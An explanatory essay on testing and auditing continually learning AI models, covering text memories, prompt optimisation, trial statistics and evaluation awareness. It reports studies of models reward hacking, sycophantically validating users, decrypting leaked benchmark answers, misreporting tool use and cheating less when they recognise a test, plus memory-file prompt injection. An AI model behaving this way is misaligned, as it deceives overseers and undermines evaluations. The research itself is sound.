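Few developers seem to have built such checks into their training software. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 reinforcement learning frameworks and lists 13 that can check whether a model's abilities have improved, but none with a mechanism for auditing new risks.

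Test-time training updates a model even more often. A model like TTT-E2E updates about every 1,000 tokens, and Diff Mining would have to run 30,000 tokens through the versions before and after each update to examine it. Auditing every update would therefore take far more computation than processing the text. A developer could instead save the fast weights from a sample of documents and compare them with the starting weights, which would show what kinds of text change the model most.

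## Is learning in text safer than learning in weights?

Auditors would have much less need to compare checkpoints if a model's weights stayed fixed after release and everything it learned went into text files. Software can list every line that changed in those files, and a person can read the list.

Safety researcher Caleb Biddulph and the 2026 essay series on learning agents both argue that learning in text is safer, and that future agents should resemble Claude Code, which keeps its memories in ordinary files that people can edit. Suppose the coding assistant has learned to use `load_ledger` and also to skip a slow security check. If each lesson is a line in a file, someone can delete the second and keep the first. A developer can also filter notes before the assistant saves them. If both lessons are in one adapter, the team can go back to an earlier copy and lose both, or train the adapter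 further and hope that only the bad habit goes away.

Biddulph adds that text has practical advantages because it is easier to debug, works with a standard model and carries over to the next one, whereas vectors that one model has learned to use may be useless to its successor.

### Optimising a prompt instead of the weights

Notes are an obvious place for facts, but reinforcement learning also teaches a model strategies. *Prompt optimisation* tries to put those into text too, by improving the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each request. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, used a method called GEPA, which works roughly like this:

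1. The model attempts many training examples with the current system prompt.
2. A reward function scores each response.
3. A second model reads the examples, responses and scores, and proposes a better prompt.
4. The software keeps the best-performing prompts and repeats the process.

*From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) writes one round of prompt optimisation as

$$S'=M_{\text{refine}}(S,\,D,\,Q)$$

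where $S$ is the current prompt, $D$ the training examples, $Q$ the feedback and $M_{\text{refine}}$ the second model. In its version, $S'$ replaces $S$ only if it scores higher on both the training examples and a separate validation set. This does the job of a gradient step, with a rewritten page in place of billions of small changes. If the coding assistant calls `get_account` and the code fails, the second model can read the error message and add a line about `load_ledger`.

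Biddulph and Carroll tested the method on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model got a higher reward for following the hint. In another, simulated users described delusional ideas, and the model got a higher reward for agreeing with those who had trusted AI advice uncritically in the past. In the third, the model had to criticise its own word puzzles, but admitting a flaw could lower its reward.

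A large majority of the prompts that caused frequent cheating described the cheating. One explicitly instructed the model to sort users into sceptics and believers and to validate the believers. When another model deleted such instructions, cheating generally fell and performance on the real goal improved. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to cheat about as often mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning. The researchers chose tasks on which a model can cheat without reasoning about it first, so the contrast may be smaller on other tasks.

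In two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Showing the second model examples from a model trained by reinforcement learning closed part of the gap. Other comparisons disagree about the size of the gap. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), GEPA's developers reported strong results against GRPO, the widely used form of reinforcement learning, while another study found that which method did better depended on the task. Some tasks need only a short instruction, and prompt optimisers often get written feedback, while GRPO gets only a score.

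Updating a prompt can also cause forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on tool use, then financial questions, then biology. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, raised accuracy on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage. The self-distillation method of Shenfeld and colleagues, which changes the weights, was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), a coding agent's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195 as it filled with lessons from particular training tasks that didn't help with later ones. Forgetting in text is easier to reverse, though, because a developer can keep the finance prompt and load it again for financial questions.

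### Can a context window hold new ideas?

Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, doubts that text can ever replace weight updates for open-ended learning. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, he distinguishes information, such as the name of a function, from knowledge, which includes new ways of thinking about a subject.

Byrnes asks readers to imagine a language model whose training data contained no linear algebra, but which has several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model could not solve tricky problems that go beyond the books. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. The model has a fixed number of layers in which to work through this chain before it outputs a token, and it starts the next token with the same weights. Byrnes thinks that taking notes wouldn't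 help, because the notes would just be more textbook material. A human student's brain changes as she studies, so after a few weeks she can understand pages that meant nothing to her at first.

One commenter replied that writing helps a model because each token it writes carries some of the result from its last layer back to its first. The commenter added that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that its early layers can use. Byrnes answered that the early layers still couldn't use those explanations. Nobody has run the experiment. Byrnes's indirect evidence includes the billions of dollars that companies spend on training data and the trouble models have with unusual private codebases, but models have improved a lot since he wrote.

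The other reply is that most jobs don't require this kind of learning. An assistant that already understands Python doesn't need a new concept to use `load_ledger`. The same commenter argued that even automating AI research might not require it, since the relevant fields already have well-developed ideas that models have learned.

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay that takes this view, would use notes between releases and leave deeper learning to the next model. Suppose a model has a context window of 1 million tokens, each task takes up 500,000 of them, and the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each. The notes then fill the remaining space in

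$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000-500{,}000}{10\times 1{,}000}=50\ \text{days}$$

by which time a better model might be available to compress them. The estimate depends on good summaries. The research group Epoch AI calculates, in *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, that 1 million tokens holds only about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots, although 40 million might hold months of experience if text and audio are enough.

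Byrnes is mainly concerned with systems that invent whole new fields, such as AIs doing research in a sealed data centre for a century. If he is right, learning in text will be enough for everyday assistants but not for the most original AI researchers, and people would have the most reason to inspect what those systems learn.

### Notes don't always show what an agent will do

A person can read a prompt and still fail to predict its effect. Biddulph and Carroll found that their clean-up sometimes left harmless-looking phrases that still caused some cheating. In the task with hints, telling the model that it was "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy answers from a fake script more often. They think a careful person could spot such phrases. A later version of the paper, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), includes an appendix on prompts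 whose misalignment isn't legible. The bug-fixing notes that nearly halved a coding agent's refusals of harmful requests are more worrying, because a reviewer would probably have seen no reason to delete them.

Agents can also ignore their notes. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tampered with the memories of agents built on 13 models. Some memories were raw records of earlier successes, and others were condensed lessons. Performance usually fell sharply when the researchers emptied the raw records or swapped in irrelevant ones. Scrambling the condensed lessons, or replacing them with filler such as "%$#&", usually made little difference.

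One of the systems, ReasoningBank, stores only condensed lessons. Removing them made its agents worse at all four kinds of web task, but irrelevant lessons and filler worked almost as well as the real ones. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the lessons' content, although someone reading the memory would naturally assume it did. Larger models relied on condensed lessons no more than smaller ones did. The gap was much smaller on factual questions, which the models could often answer without any memory.

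Zhao and colleagues mainly measured success rates, so they might have missed cases where an agent acted on a lesson without changing whether it succeeded. Developers could also use their method to check whether a note matters, by replacing it with filler and running the agent again. This is much harder to do with one lesson in a set of weights.

A model can recall a note correctly and still fail to apply it. In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (2026), an agent remembers that a user has a pollen allergy but doesn't take it into account when planning a spring outing.

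The opposite problem is a model that uses a memory without saying so. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open models questions along with evidence of the user's preferences, such as political views. The evidence was either in the user's message or in something a tool returned, such as personal notes or emails, which is how many agents receive their memories. The researchers measured how often an answer followed the preference while the written reasoning never recorded a decision to do so:

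$$\text{unstated use}=\text{share of answers that follow the preference}\times(1-\text{share of those that state the decision})$$

Unstated use is the share of all answers that follow the preference without stating the decision to do so. If half the answers follow the preference and 40% of those state the decision, unstated use is $0.5\times0.6=30\%$. In all 15 models, it was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user's message. Instructing the models to say where their information came from narrowed this difference in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unstated use rose for preferences in the user's message. GPT-5.6 Luna, acting as a monitor, detected tailored answers with an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.73. Seeing the model's reasoning did not clearly help it when the preference came from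 a tool.

### Harm from true memories

Even true memories stored without malicious intent can cause trouble in these systems. *PersistBench* (2026) calls it *memory-induced sycophancy* when a user's stored beliefs sway an answer that should be neutral and factual. In *Beyond Similarity* (2026), the average rate of sycophantic failures was 19.3% without memory and about 37.5–44.9% with true memories from ordinary use. *OP-Bench* (2026) found that models attended substantially more to retrieved memories than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length.

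*Beyond Similarity* also found that a user's remembered traits could change the settings an agent chose for its tools. A memory that a user likes speed or tolerates risk could affect whether the agent checked its work, asked for approval or kept a way to undo a change. The coding assistant might correctly note that its team "prefers quick fixes" and then start to skip tests. Deleting the note would solve the problem, but someone would first have to realize that the note was the cause.

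### Can anyone keep up with the edits?

The model in the 50-day calculation writes 10,000 tokens of notes a day, or about 7,500 words, which takes a person half an hour to read. A company with 1,000 such assistants would need about 60 full-time employees to read all their notes.

Text also spreads easily because almost any model can follow written instructions, whereas an adapter works only with the model it was made for. *Prosaic Continual Learning* lists the direct transfer of lessons from one deployment to later models as an advantage, but harmful instructions can spread in the same way. In March 2026, Cisco researchers showed that malicious instructions in Claude Code's memory file could change its behaviour across sessions and projects, as Leshin, Shah and Timmis (2026) report in *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*.

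Their paper, presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, describes a way to score edits automatically. It deals with skill files, which give an agent instructions for particular kinds of task, and with one trait, the tendency to seek sensitive data such as passwords. An *embedding model* turns the old and new versions of a file into vectors $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ of length one, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score is

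$$\text{score}=w\cdot\frac{e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}}{\lVert e_{\text{new}}-e_{\text{old}}\rVert}+b$$

where $w$ is the direction of the trait and $b$ an offset, both fitted to labelled examples. A positive score means that the edit makes the skill seek more sensitive data. The idea is the same as for a persona vector, except that it uses the meaning of a text in place of a model's activations.

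Leshin and colleagues took 63 public skill files from one repository and wrote edits that clearly increased or decreased the trait, which gave 68 pairs. They scored each pair with a direction fitted to the other 67. The score had the right sign for 62 pairs (91.2%), and the scores had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the labels. Keyword rules got 63.2% of pairs right, and GPT-5.4 judged all 68 edits correctly.

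With so few pairs, the true accuracy on similar edits could plausibly be between 82% and 96%. A larger problem is that every edit in the test was meant to change the trait. In real use nearly all edits are harmless, so the rate of false alarms matters most, and the test doesn't measure it. Dividing by the length of the difference may make false alarms more likely, because a corrected typo then counts as much as a rewritten section. The researchers also scored the files without testing whether the edits changed what an agent did.

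The study shows that judging edits by their meaning works better than judging them by keywords, at least for obvious edits to one kind of file. It also gives some unintended support to the case for learning in text, because an ordinary language model could read the edits and judge them all correctly. The study's method is fast and gives the same score every time, so a developer could use it to screen every edit and send the doubtful ones to a stronger model or a person.

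### Between text and weights

Some designs store a memory in a form people can't read but tie it to a text they can read. A *Cartridge* is a short list of attention keys and values that a developer trains to stand in for a much longer document. Sakana AI's Doc-to-LoRA uses a second network to turn a document directly into an adapter. In both cases an auditor can read the source document, delete the whole memory, or compare the model's answers with those it gives when the document is in the context window. That comparison covers only a sample of answers, so it could miss distortions from the compression. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, a change of subject hurt Cartridges less than prompts, but Cartridges didn't help the model much with new tasks.

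The essay series suggests that a developer could use prompt optimisation for the updates that matter most for safety and reinforcement learning for the rest, although it may be hard to tell in advance which ones matter most. Another proposal is to let one copy of a model learn freely in its weights and then write brief general advice for the checkpoint that testers examined. That checkpoint does the actual job, so the learning copy could influence the work only through a text short enough to check. The advice could still contain harmless-looking phrases with unexpected effects, and if Byrnes is right, the tested checkpoint wouldn't understand advice about truly new ideas.

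The series also argues that early choices could settle which approach the field uses. Once developers have built tools around text memories and rely on them to find bugs, they would switch to a weight-based method only if it were considerably better. The series compares this to models' written reasoning, which is useful enough to companies that they would need a large gain to accept a less readable replacement. The products of late 2026 fit the argument fairly well, since ChatGPT, Claude and the main coding agents all keep notes. But a company can keep notes and still train the weights on live use, as Cursor does with Composer, so a standard format for text memories wouldn't by itself prevent opaque updates. The series acknowledges one drawback, which is that better text memories also make agents more capable. The safety benefit depends on whether text memories replace learning in weights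 or merely add to it.

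## How can a model that keeps changing be tested?

An evaluation at release covers only an assistant's behavior at that time, so someone has to check it again after the assistant learns, whether it stores what it learned in notes or in weights.

### How test results go out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a self-updating coding assistant that did well in three checks before release. It refused to write malware, gave only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and wrote secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months. Some are security researchers who discuss real vulnerabilities, so the assistant gets better at exploiting them. Others object when it refuses a request, saying they are professionals who need the code for testing. Most are telling the truth, and the assistant learns that complying usually satisfies them. Although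 nobody has attacked the assistant, its pre-release results on malware and vulnerabilities are no longer accurate.

Stephanie Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 talk that she updated in 2026, that current evaluations are too expensive to repeat after every update. In one of her hypothetical scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

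Memory makes each evaluation harder too. Automated tools can put a current model through thousands of scenarios, starting each one from scratch. An agent in use may have months of memories, and *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that testers can't easily reproduce them. Testers can fill a memory store with invented notes, but it is much harder to imitate a chain of events in which, say, the assistant suggests a quick fix in March, the fix causes an outage in May, and the team's reaction changes how the assistant writes its notes from then on. Developers may test without realistic memories and hope that the results carry over to agents in use. The essay expresses cautious optimism that this would be good enough if the updates are bounded and stored as text.

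An agent can also learn dangerous material that its developer filtered out of the pre-training data. A frozen model can absorb only a limited amount of such material from its context window, but a continual learner can build up the missing knowledge over months. The developer could filter what the model learns from, but a malicious user could supply the material in pieces that each look harmless. Filtering is easier for a fine-tuning service, which can screen the whole dataset at once. Unless the developer can filter the agent's notes instead, finding no dangerous knowledge in a test at release is weak evidence that the system will have none six months later.

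Testing a single checkpoint can also miss problems before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught some recent incidents, which arose much earlier in development. In November 2026, Apollo announced a pilot in which six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess models during training and internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

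### How many trials are enough?

Suppose testers give a model $n$ requests, drawn at random from the kind it receives in use, and judge each reply as acceptable or as a failure. If the model fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Testers who want 95% confidence need this chance to be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

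For $p=0.1\%$ this gives 2,995, so about 3,000 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A single failure among the 3,000 raises the upper limit on the rate to about 0.16%.

A 0.1% limit on failures is not very strict. It would have allowed Cursor's autocomplete model more than 400,000 failures a day in 2025. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million requests takes 3 million trials without a failure.

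Now suppose the model updates 1,000 times and the testers run 3,000 new trials after each update. If every version failed just over 0.1% of the time, about 50 of them would still pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all 1,000 versions together, the testers can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, which leaves 0.005% for each:

$$n=\frac{\ln(0.05/1{,}000)}{\ln 0.999}\approx 9{,}900$$

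That makes 9.9 million clean trials in all. The stricter standard about triples the work per update, and the rest of the increase comes from repeating the test 1,000 times.

At one update every five hours, 1,000 updates take about seven months, and the testers need to run 33 trials a minute. That is easy if each trial is one short reply. If each trial is an hour of work by an agent, the total is more than 1,100 years of agent time, although many copies can work at once. Personalised models need even more trials. If 1,000 customers each had an adapter that updated 1,000 times, a joint guarantee would take about 16,800 trials per version, or 16.8 billion in all.

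These figures apply only if the test requests resemble real ones and the testers notice every failure. If an automated grader misses half of the failures, 3,000 clean trials show only that the failure rate is below 0.2%.

Testers could save a lot of work if they knew how much an update could change a model's replies. If each update altered the replies to at most one request in 100,000, ten updates could raise the failure rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so the old trials would still be useful. The next section discusses whether anyone can guarantee such a limit.

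### When the model learns from the test

Testers could use the same 9,900 prompts for all 1,000 versions, and the calculation would still hold, as long as the updates didn't depend on the test results.

A test score can stop being a reliable estimate of a model's failure rate once the model is trained on the test results. Suppose a model fails on 1% of all requests, including 30 of 3,000 test prompts, and the developer trains it on those 30 until it passes them all. A perfect score on 3,000 prompts would normally be evidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But if the model has learned only those 30 answers, it still fails on about 1% of other requests.

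Keeping the prompts secret from the model helps, but doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the developer learns only whether each version passed, and uses that to decide how to train the next one. Each result has two possible values, so 1,000 results can lead to as many as $2^{1000}$ different histories, each with a different model at the end. A guarantee that holds whatever happens has to cover all of them:

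$$n\approx\frac{1{,}000\ln 2+\ln 20}{0.001}\approx 700{,}000$$

The testers would need a set of about 700,000 prompts, 70 times as many as when the updates didn't depend on the results, and would have to run all of them on every version. This is the worst case, and a developer who isn't trying to beat the test would probably weaken it much less. But if the testers drew a new random set for each version, 9,900 prompts per set would be enough, even if the developer responded to every earlier result.

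A model that learns from test conversations gets far more information than a single pass-or-fail result would provide. Chan warns that repeatedly running the same evaluations could lead models to overfit to them, especially if they learn from implicit feedback. The simplest protection is to test a copy of the model and then discard the copy, so that the main system never learns from the test.

A model can also find test answers while it is taking the test. BrowseComp is a public test of how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that its answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and GitHub pages. Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes recognised the test and decrypted its answers. A frozen model loses these answers when the session ends, but a continual learner could remember them for the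 next test.

Chan suggests another way to get new test cases with little effort, called *metamorphic testing*. Testers change a request in a way that should make no difference and check that the model's behaviour stays the same. Her example is a self-driving car, which should obey traffic laws equally by day and by night, even if the laws change. The coding assistant could get the same malware request twice, once with `get_account` and once with `load_ledger`, and should refuse both. The method doesn't need a fixed list of correct answers, which suits a model whose correct answers change. But a model that complied with both requests would also pass, so testers still need to check some answers directly. At the time of the talk, researchers had not applied the method to continual learning, and Chan doubted that it would be sufficient.

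### Tests that can stop at any time

People who run a learning system will want to check results as they come in, but the calculations above fix the number of trials in advance. If testers instead apply an ordinary 5% significance test after every trial and act on the first significant result, they will raise false alarms much more than 5% of the time.

*Sequential tests* are designed for continuous checking. One version keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each failure multiplies the score by 5, and each success multiplies it by about 0.996. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a failure rate of 0.5% divided by its probability at a rate of 0.1% ($0.5/0.1=5$ and $99.5/99.9\approx0.996$). If the true rate is 0.1% or less, the score doesn't grow on average. By *Ville's inequality*, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

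The testers can therefore check the score after every trial, stop whenever they like, and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Two failures in the first 50 trials give a score of $5^2\times0.996^{48}\approx20.6$, which is enough to raise the alarm. If the true failure rate is 0.5%, the alarm comes after 740 to 1,140 trials on average.

The model may also change during the test, even in response to earlier results. The 5% limit applies to the whole series of updates as long as the prompts are fresh and every version fails at most 0.1% of the time.

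The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence. A long run of successes also makes the test slow to react, because 3,000 successes reduce the score to about 0.000006. If the failure rate then jumped to 0.5%, the test would need roughly 4,000 more trials to raise an alarm. Testers can avoid this by starting a new score at each update, but they then have to divide the 5% among the scores, as before.

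### Testing where a system might go

These methods all check versions of a model that already exist. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose that evaluators also study how a system might change next, which they call *trajectory-centred evaluation*.

After each turn, a rule $U$ updates the system's state $z_{s,t}$ (its weights, memories and conversation so far):

$$z_{s,t+1}=U(z_{s,t},\,x,\,y,\,r)$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ the system's reply and $r$ the feedback. The state is far too large to evaluate directly, and most of it has no clear connection to behaviour. Evaluators therefore summarise it in a *behavioural profile* $b_{s,t}$, much as psychologists describe a person by traits instead of by genes and life history. The profile contains *capabilities*, which are things the system can do, and *propensities*, which are things it tends to do, such as refuse certain requests. The series of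 profiles over many sessions is the system's behavioural trajectory.

The profile does not include specific facts or permissions. Two copies of an assistant could have the same profile and pose very different risks if one had memorised a password and had permission to send email.

The proposal has two goals: to map the profiles a system could reach and to forecast how a particular copy's profile will change. To map the profiles, evaluators would build a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where many copies of the system learn through long series of sessions. The evaluators could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to the replies, or let the system choose its next task. They would pause the learning at regular intervals to measure the profile. For the coding assistant, they might simulate six months with a careful team and six months with an impatient one, and test its refusals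 after every simulated week.

The measurements would also be used to train a *predictive monitor*. Each training example would contain a state, the inputs that followed, and the profile that the evaluators later measured. After release, the monitor might estimate the chance that one customer's assistant would fall below a 95% refusal rate within 20 sessions. It would also need to indicate how certain the forecast was and flag inputs that looked like an attempt to manipulate the system.

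Sandbox testing still has a sampling problem, because each trial is a whole trajectory of sessions. If 60 simulated trajectories all end well, testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of such trajectories go wrong. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trajectories without a failure, or 1.5 million sessions if each trajectory has 500.

The paper that proposes this contains no experiments, but some parts of the proposal have precedents. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite Bigelow and colleagues, who in 2025 used a statistical model to predict how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context window. Shao and colleagues ran experiments that resemble small sandboxes on agents that learn from their own experience, but did not try to forecast what would happen.

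OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests a related kind of forecast on real products. OpenAI took recent conversations, removed the old model's replies and had the new model write its own. It counted the failures to predict how often they would occur after release, then compared the predictions with real use. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in advance. Across several GPT-5 models, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were much larger. The method would also have found the one new kind of misalignment OpenAI identified in the traffic it studied, in which a model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search.

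These forecasts are accurate enough to be useful, but each one covered a frozen model writing a single reply. Forecasting a continual learner's behavior would also require predicting what users would teach it. Even with frozen models, some of the errors came from changes in what people asked, although unrealistic simulation caused more.

### Two obstacles to forecasting

Pacchiardi and colleagues name two features of learning systems that could defeat their own proposal.

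*Chaotic sensitivity* means that tiny differences between two states grow exponentially, as in weather forecasting. If the difference starts at $\delta_0$ and grows at rate $\lambda$, then after $t$ sessions it is

$$\delta_t=\delta_0\,e^{\lambda t}$$

If the difference between two nearly identical copies of a model doubles every session, measuring the starting state 1,000 times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only about ten sessions, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$. A monitor trained in the sandbox could therefore fail on a customer's assistant that started out almost exactly like one of the sandbox copies.

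*Multiple attractors* are separate patterns of behaviour that a system can settle into, depending on where it starts. Suppose the coding assistant decides whether to skip a slow security check by recalling three random cases from the previous week and doing whatever it did in most of them. If it skipped the check in a share $x$ of last week's cases, this week's share will be

$$x'=3x^2-2x^3$$

If the share starts at 40%, it falls to 35%, 28% and 20% over the next three weeks and continues towards zero. If it starts at 60%, it rises to 65%, 72% and 80% and continues towards 100%. If every copy in the sandbox started below 50%, the evaluators would wrongly conclude that the assistant always becomes more careful.

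One pair of nearly identical copies that move rapidly apart can prove that chaos exists, and one copy that settles somewhere new can prove that there are multiple attractors. No number of well-behaved trajectories can rule out either obstacle, because an untested state might be an exception.

The sandbox is still useful. If the simulated sessions resemble ordinary use, 3,000 good trajectories show that ordinary use rarely leads to a bad outcome, even if a bad attractor exists somewhere. They don't show that an attacker would rarely cause one, because an attacker can search for the inputs that lead to it.

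Developers might be able to design systems that avoid these obstacles. One suggestion is a *contractive* update rule, which brings different states closer together over time and so makes long forecasts possible. But if two assistants differ only because one has learned about `load_ledger`, a strictly contractive rule will gradually erase that difference as both go on to have the same experiences, which could be hard to accept. Other suggestions include limiting how much experience a system can build up, and pausing or reversing its learning when forecasts become unreliable.

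Pacchiardi and colleagues also reply to the objection that filters on a model's outputs already provide enough protection. They say filters will still catch plainly harmful text, but may miss a new ability or tendency, or detect it too late. Another objection is that developers already fine-tune and attack their models before release to see what the models could become. The researchers reply that these tests don't account for how each copy is actually being used. They also reject retesting a system after every step, as in traditional online learning, because that works for a few well-defined tasks but not for a general assistant that learns separately from each user.

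Some critics may object that users already build agents that nobody tested in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree, and argue that such agents need the same kind of evaluation because they already learn in context. The most pessimistic objection is that every general-purpose learner will be chaotic or have multiple attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle the question. This reply is less convincing because, by their own argument, it is much easier for experiments to show that a system has these problems than that it doesn't.

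### Models that recognise tests

Testing also relies on a model behaving the same way in tests as in ordinary use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that a continual learner might learn to associate formal questions and systematic probing with evaluations, and respond to them more cautiously.

Models already recognise many tests without any learning after release. Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, and notes that the model doesn't always express this awareness in words. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where the model internally treated a situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of this in 43% of transcripts from its automated audit, compared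 with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for reporting little about whether this made the model behave better or worse.

Some Chinese models, like some American ones, can detect safety tests. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found this ability in several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

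Recognising a test can greatly change how a model behaves. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment that placed Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the same line barely changed the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%.

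The effect doesn't always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the test or a false one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions. This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line mentioned agent behaviour, which hinted at the test's purpose.

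For a model under repeated testing, recognition can look like improvement. If the model recognises a share $q$ of test cases, the testers measure

$$f_{\text{measured}}=q\,f_{\text{recognised}}+(1-q)\,f_{\text{real}}$$

where $f_{\text{recognised}}$ is the failure rate on the cases it recognises and $f_{\text{real}}$ is the rate in ordinary use. Take 7% and 34% for these, as in the experiment with Fable 5.2. If the model recognises 20% of the cases in January and 80% in June, the measured rate falls from 28.6% to 12.4%, while behaviour in ordinary use hasn't changed at all. Running more trials would only measure the wrong number more precisely.

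Tests based on real conversations are much harder for a model to recognise than traditional tests. In a study by OpenAI, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.4% of real traffic, 5.1% of simulated traffic and almost 100% of traditional tests. OpenAI has also simulated coding agents' work, using a second model to imitate the responses of their tools. When the second model had access to the original files and records of earlier tool use, a classifier could barely distinguish the simulated work from real work.

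Replaying conversations is a less straightforward test if the model keeps learning, because it may already have learned from them. A developer could avoid this by setting aside a random sample before each update and never training on it. A sample of 9,900 requests would be about one in every 8,400 that Cursor's autocomplete model receives in five hours. Testers could replay the sample on a copy of the live system, including its accumulated memories, and then delete the copy. They would not have to invent months of experience for the system, but they would need users' permission to use the conversations and memories.

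A random sample of ordinary use contains few attempts to misuse the model and few emergencies. OpenAI doesn't expect its method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Testers still need purpose-built cases for those dangers, and models recognise these cases as tests most easily.

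## Can it be proved that an update is safe?

A proof could cover every version of a model that an update might produce, before anyone knows what the model will learn, whereas tests cover only the versions and requests that testers try. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt so far at such a proof.

They start with a *specification*, a precise, checkable statement of what the model must keep doing. They write it as a function $\phi(\theta,x,y)$, which scores a model with weights $\theta$ on an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. Lower scores are better, and in their experiments the average score is the error rate. An *update mechanism* $\mathcal M$ is any procedure that takes the current weights and some new data $\mathcal D'$ and returns a change to the weights. It is *δ-safe* if

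$$\text{for all }\mathcal D':\quad \mathbb E_{x,y}\big[\phi(\theta+\mathcal M(\theta,\mathcal D'),\,x,\,y)\big]\le\delta$$

In other words, whatever data arrives, the updated model's average score on the original task is at most $\delta$. For a coding assistant that must refuse at least 99% of malware requests, $\phi$ could be 1 for a request it answers and 0 for one it refuses, with $\delta=0.01$.

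In this definition, "whatever data arrives" includes data chosen by an attacker. The definition doesn't require the model to learn anything, so a mechanism that never changes the weights is δ-safe if the original model met the specification.

To allow some learning, a developer needs to know which weight values are safe. A *locally invariant domain* is a connected region of weights that contains the current ones and in which every point meets the specification. The developer can use any training method, as long as the software moves the weights back into the region whenever an update takes them outside it. A larger region leaves the model more room to learn.

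### A chain of weights

Suppose a network consists of $L$ weights in a row, all equal to 1. It multiplies its input by each weight in turn, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. The specification is that this output must stay at least 0.5. If every weight may fall by up to $d$, the worst case is that they all fall together, so

$$(1-d)^L\ge0.5\quad\Longrightarrow\quad d\le1-0.5^{1/L}$$

With 2 weights, each may fall by 0.29. The limit drops to 0.083 with 8 weights and 0.021 with 32. The allowed region shrinks because the effects of small changes in successive layers multiply.

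This region is a box, meaning that each weight can move within its own range regardless of the others. Other boxes would also be safe. In one, 31 of the 32 weights stay fixed and the last one can fall by 0.5. Which box is most useful depends on which weights will need to change later.

### Checking a whole region at once

A box contains too many models to test one by one, so *interval bound propagation* covers them all in one calculation by running the network on ranges of numbers. If both weights in the two-weight chain are between 0.71 and 1.29, an input of 1 becomes something between 0.71 and 1.29 after the first weight, and between 0.50 and 1.66 after the second.

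For a classifier, the calculation gives a range for the score of each class. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues compare the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible score for every other class. If the correct class still scores highest, every model in the box classifies that example correctly. This takes at most four times as much computation as running the network normally.

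The ranges can be much wider than they need to be. Suppose a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 sets the value $h$ of one neuron, two later neurons copy that value, and the output is the difference between the copies. The true output is $h-h=0$ for every model in the box. Interval arithmetic treats the copies as if they could vary separately:

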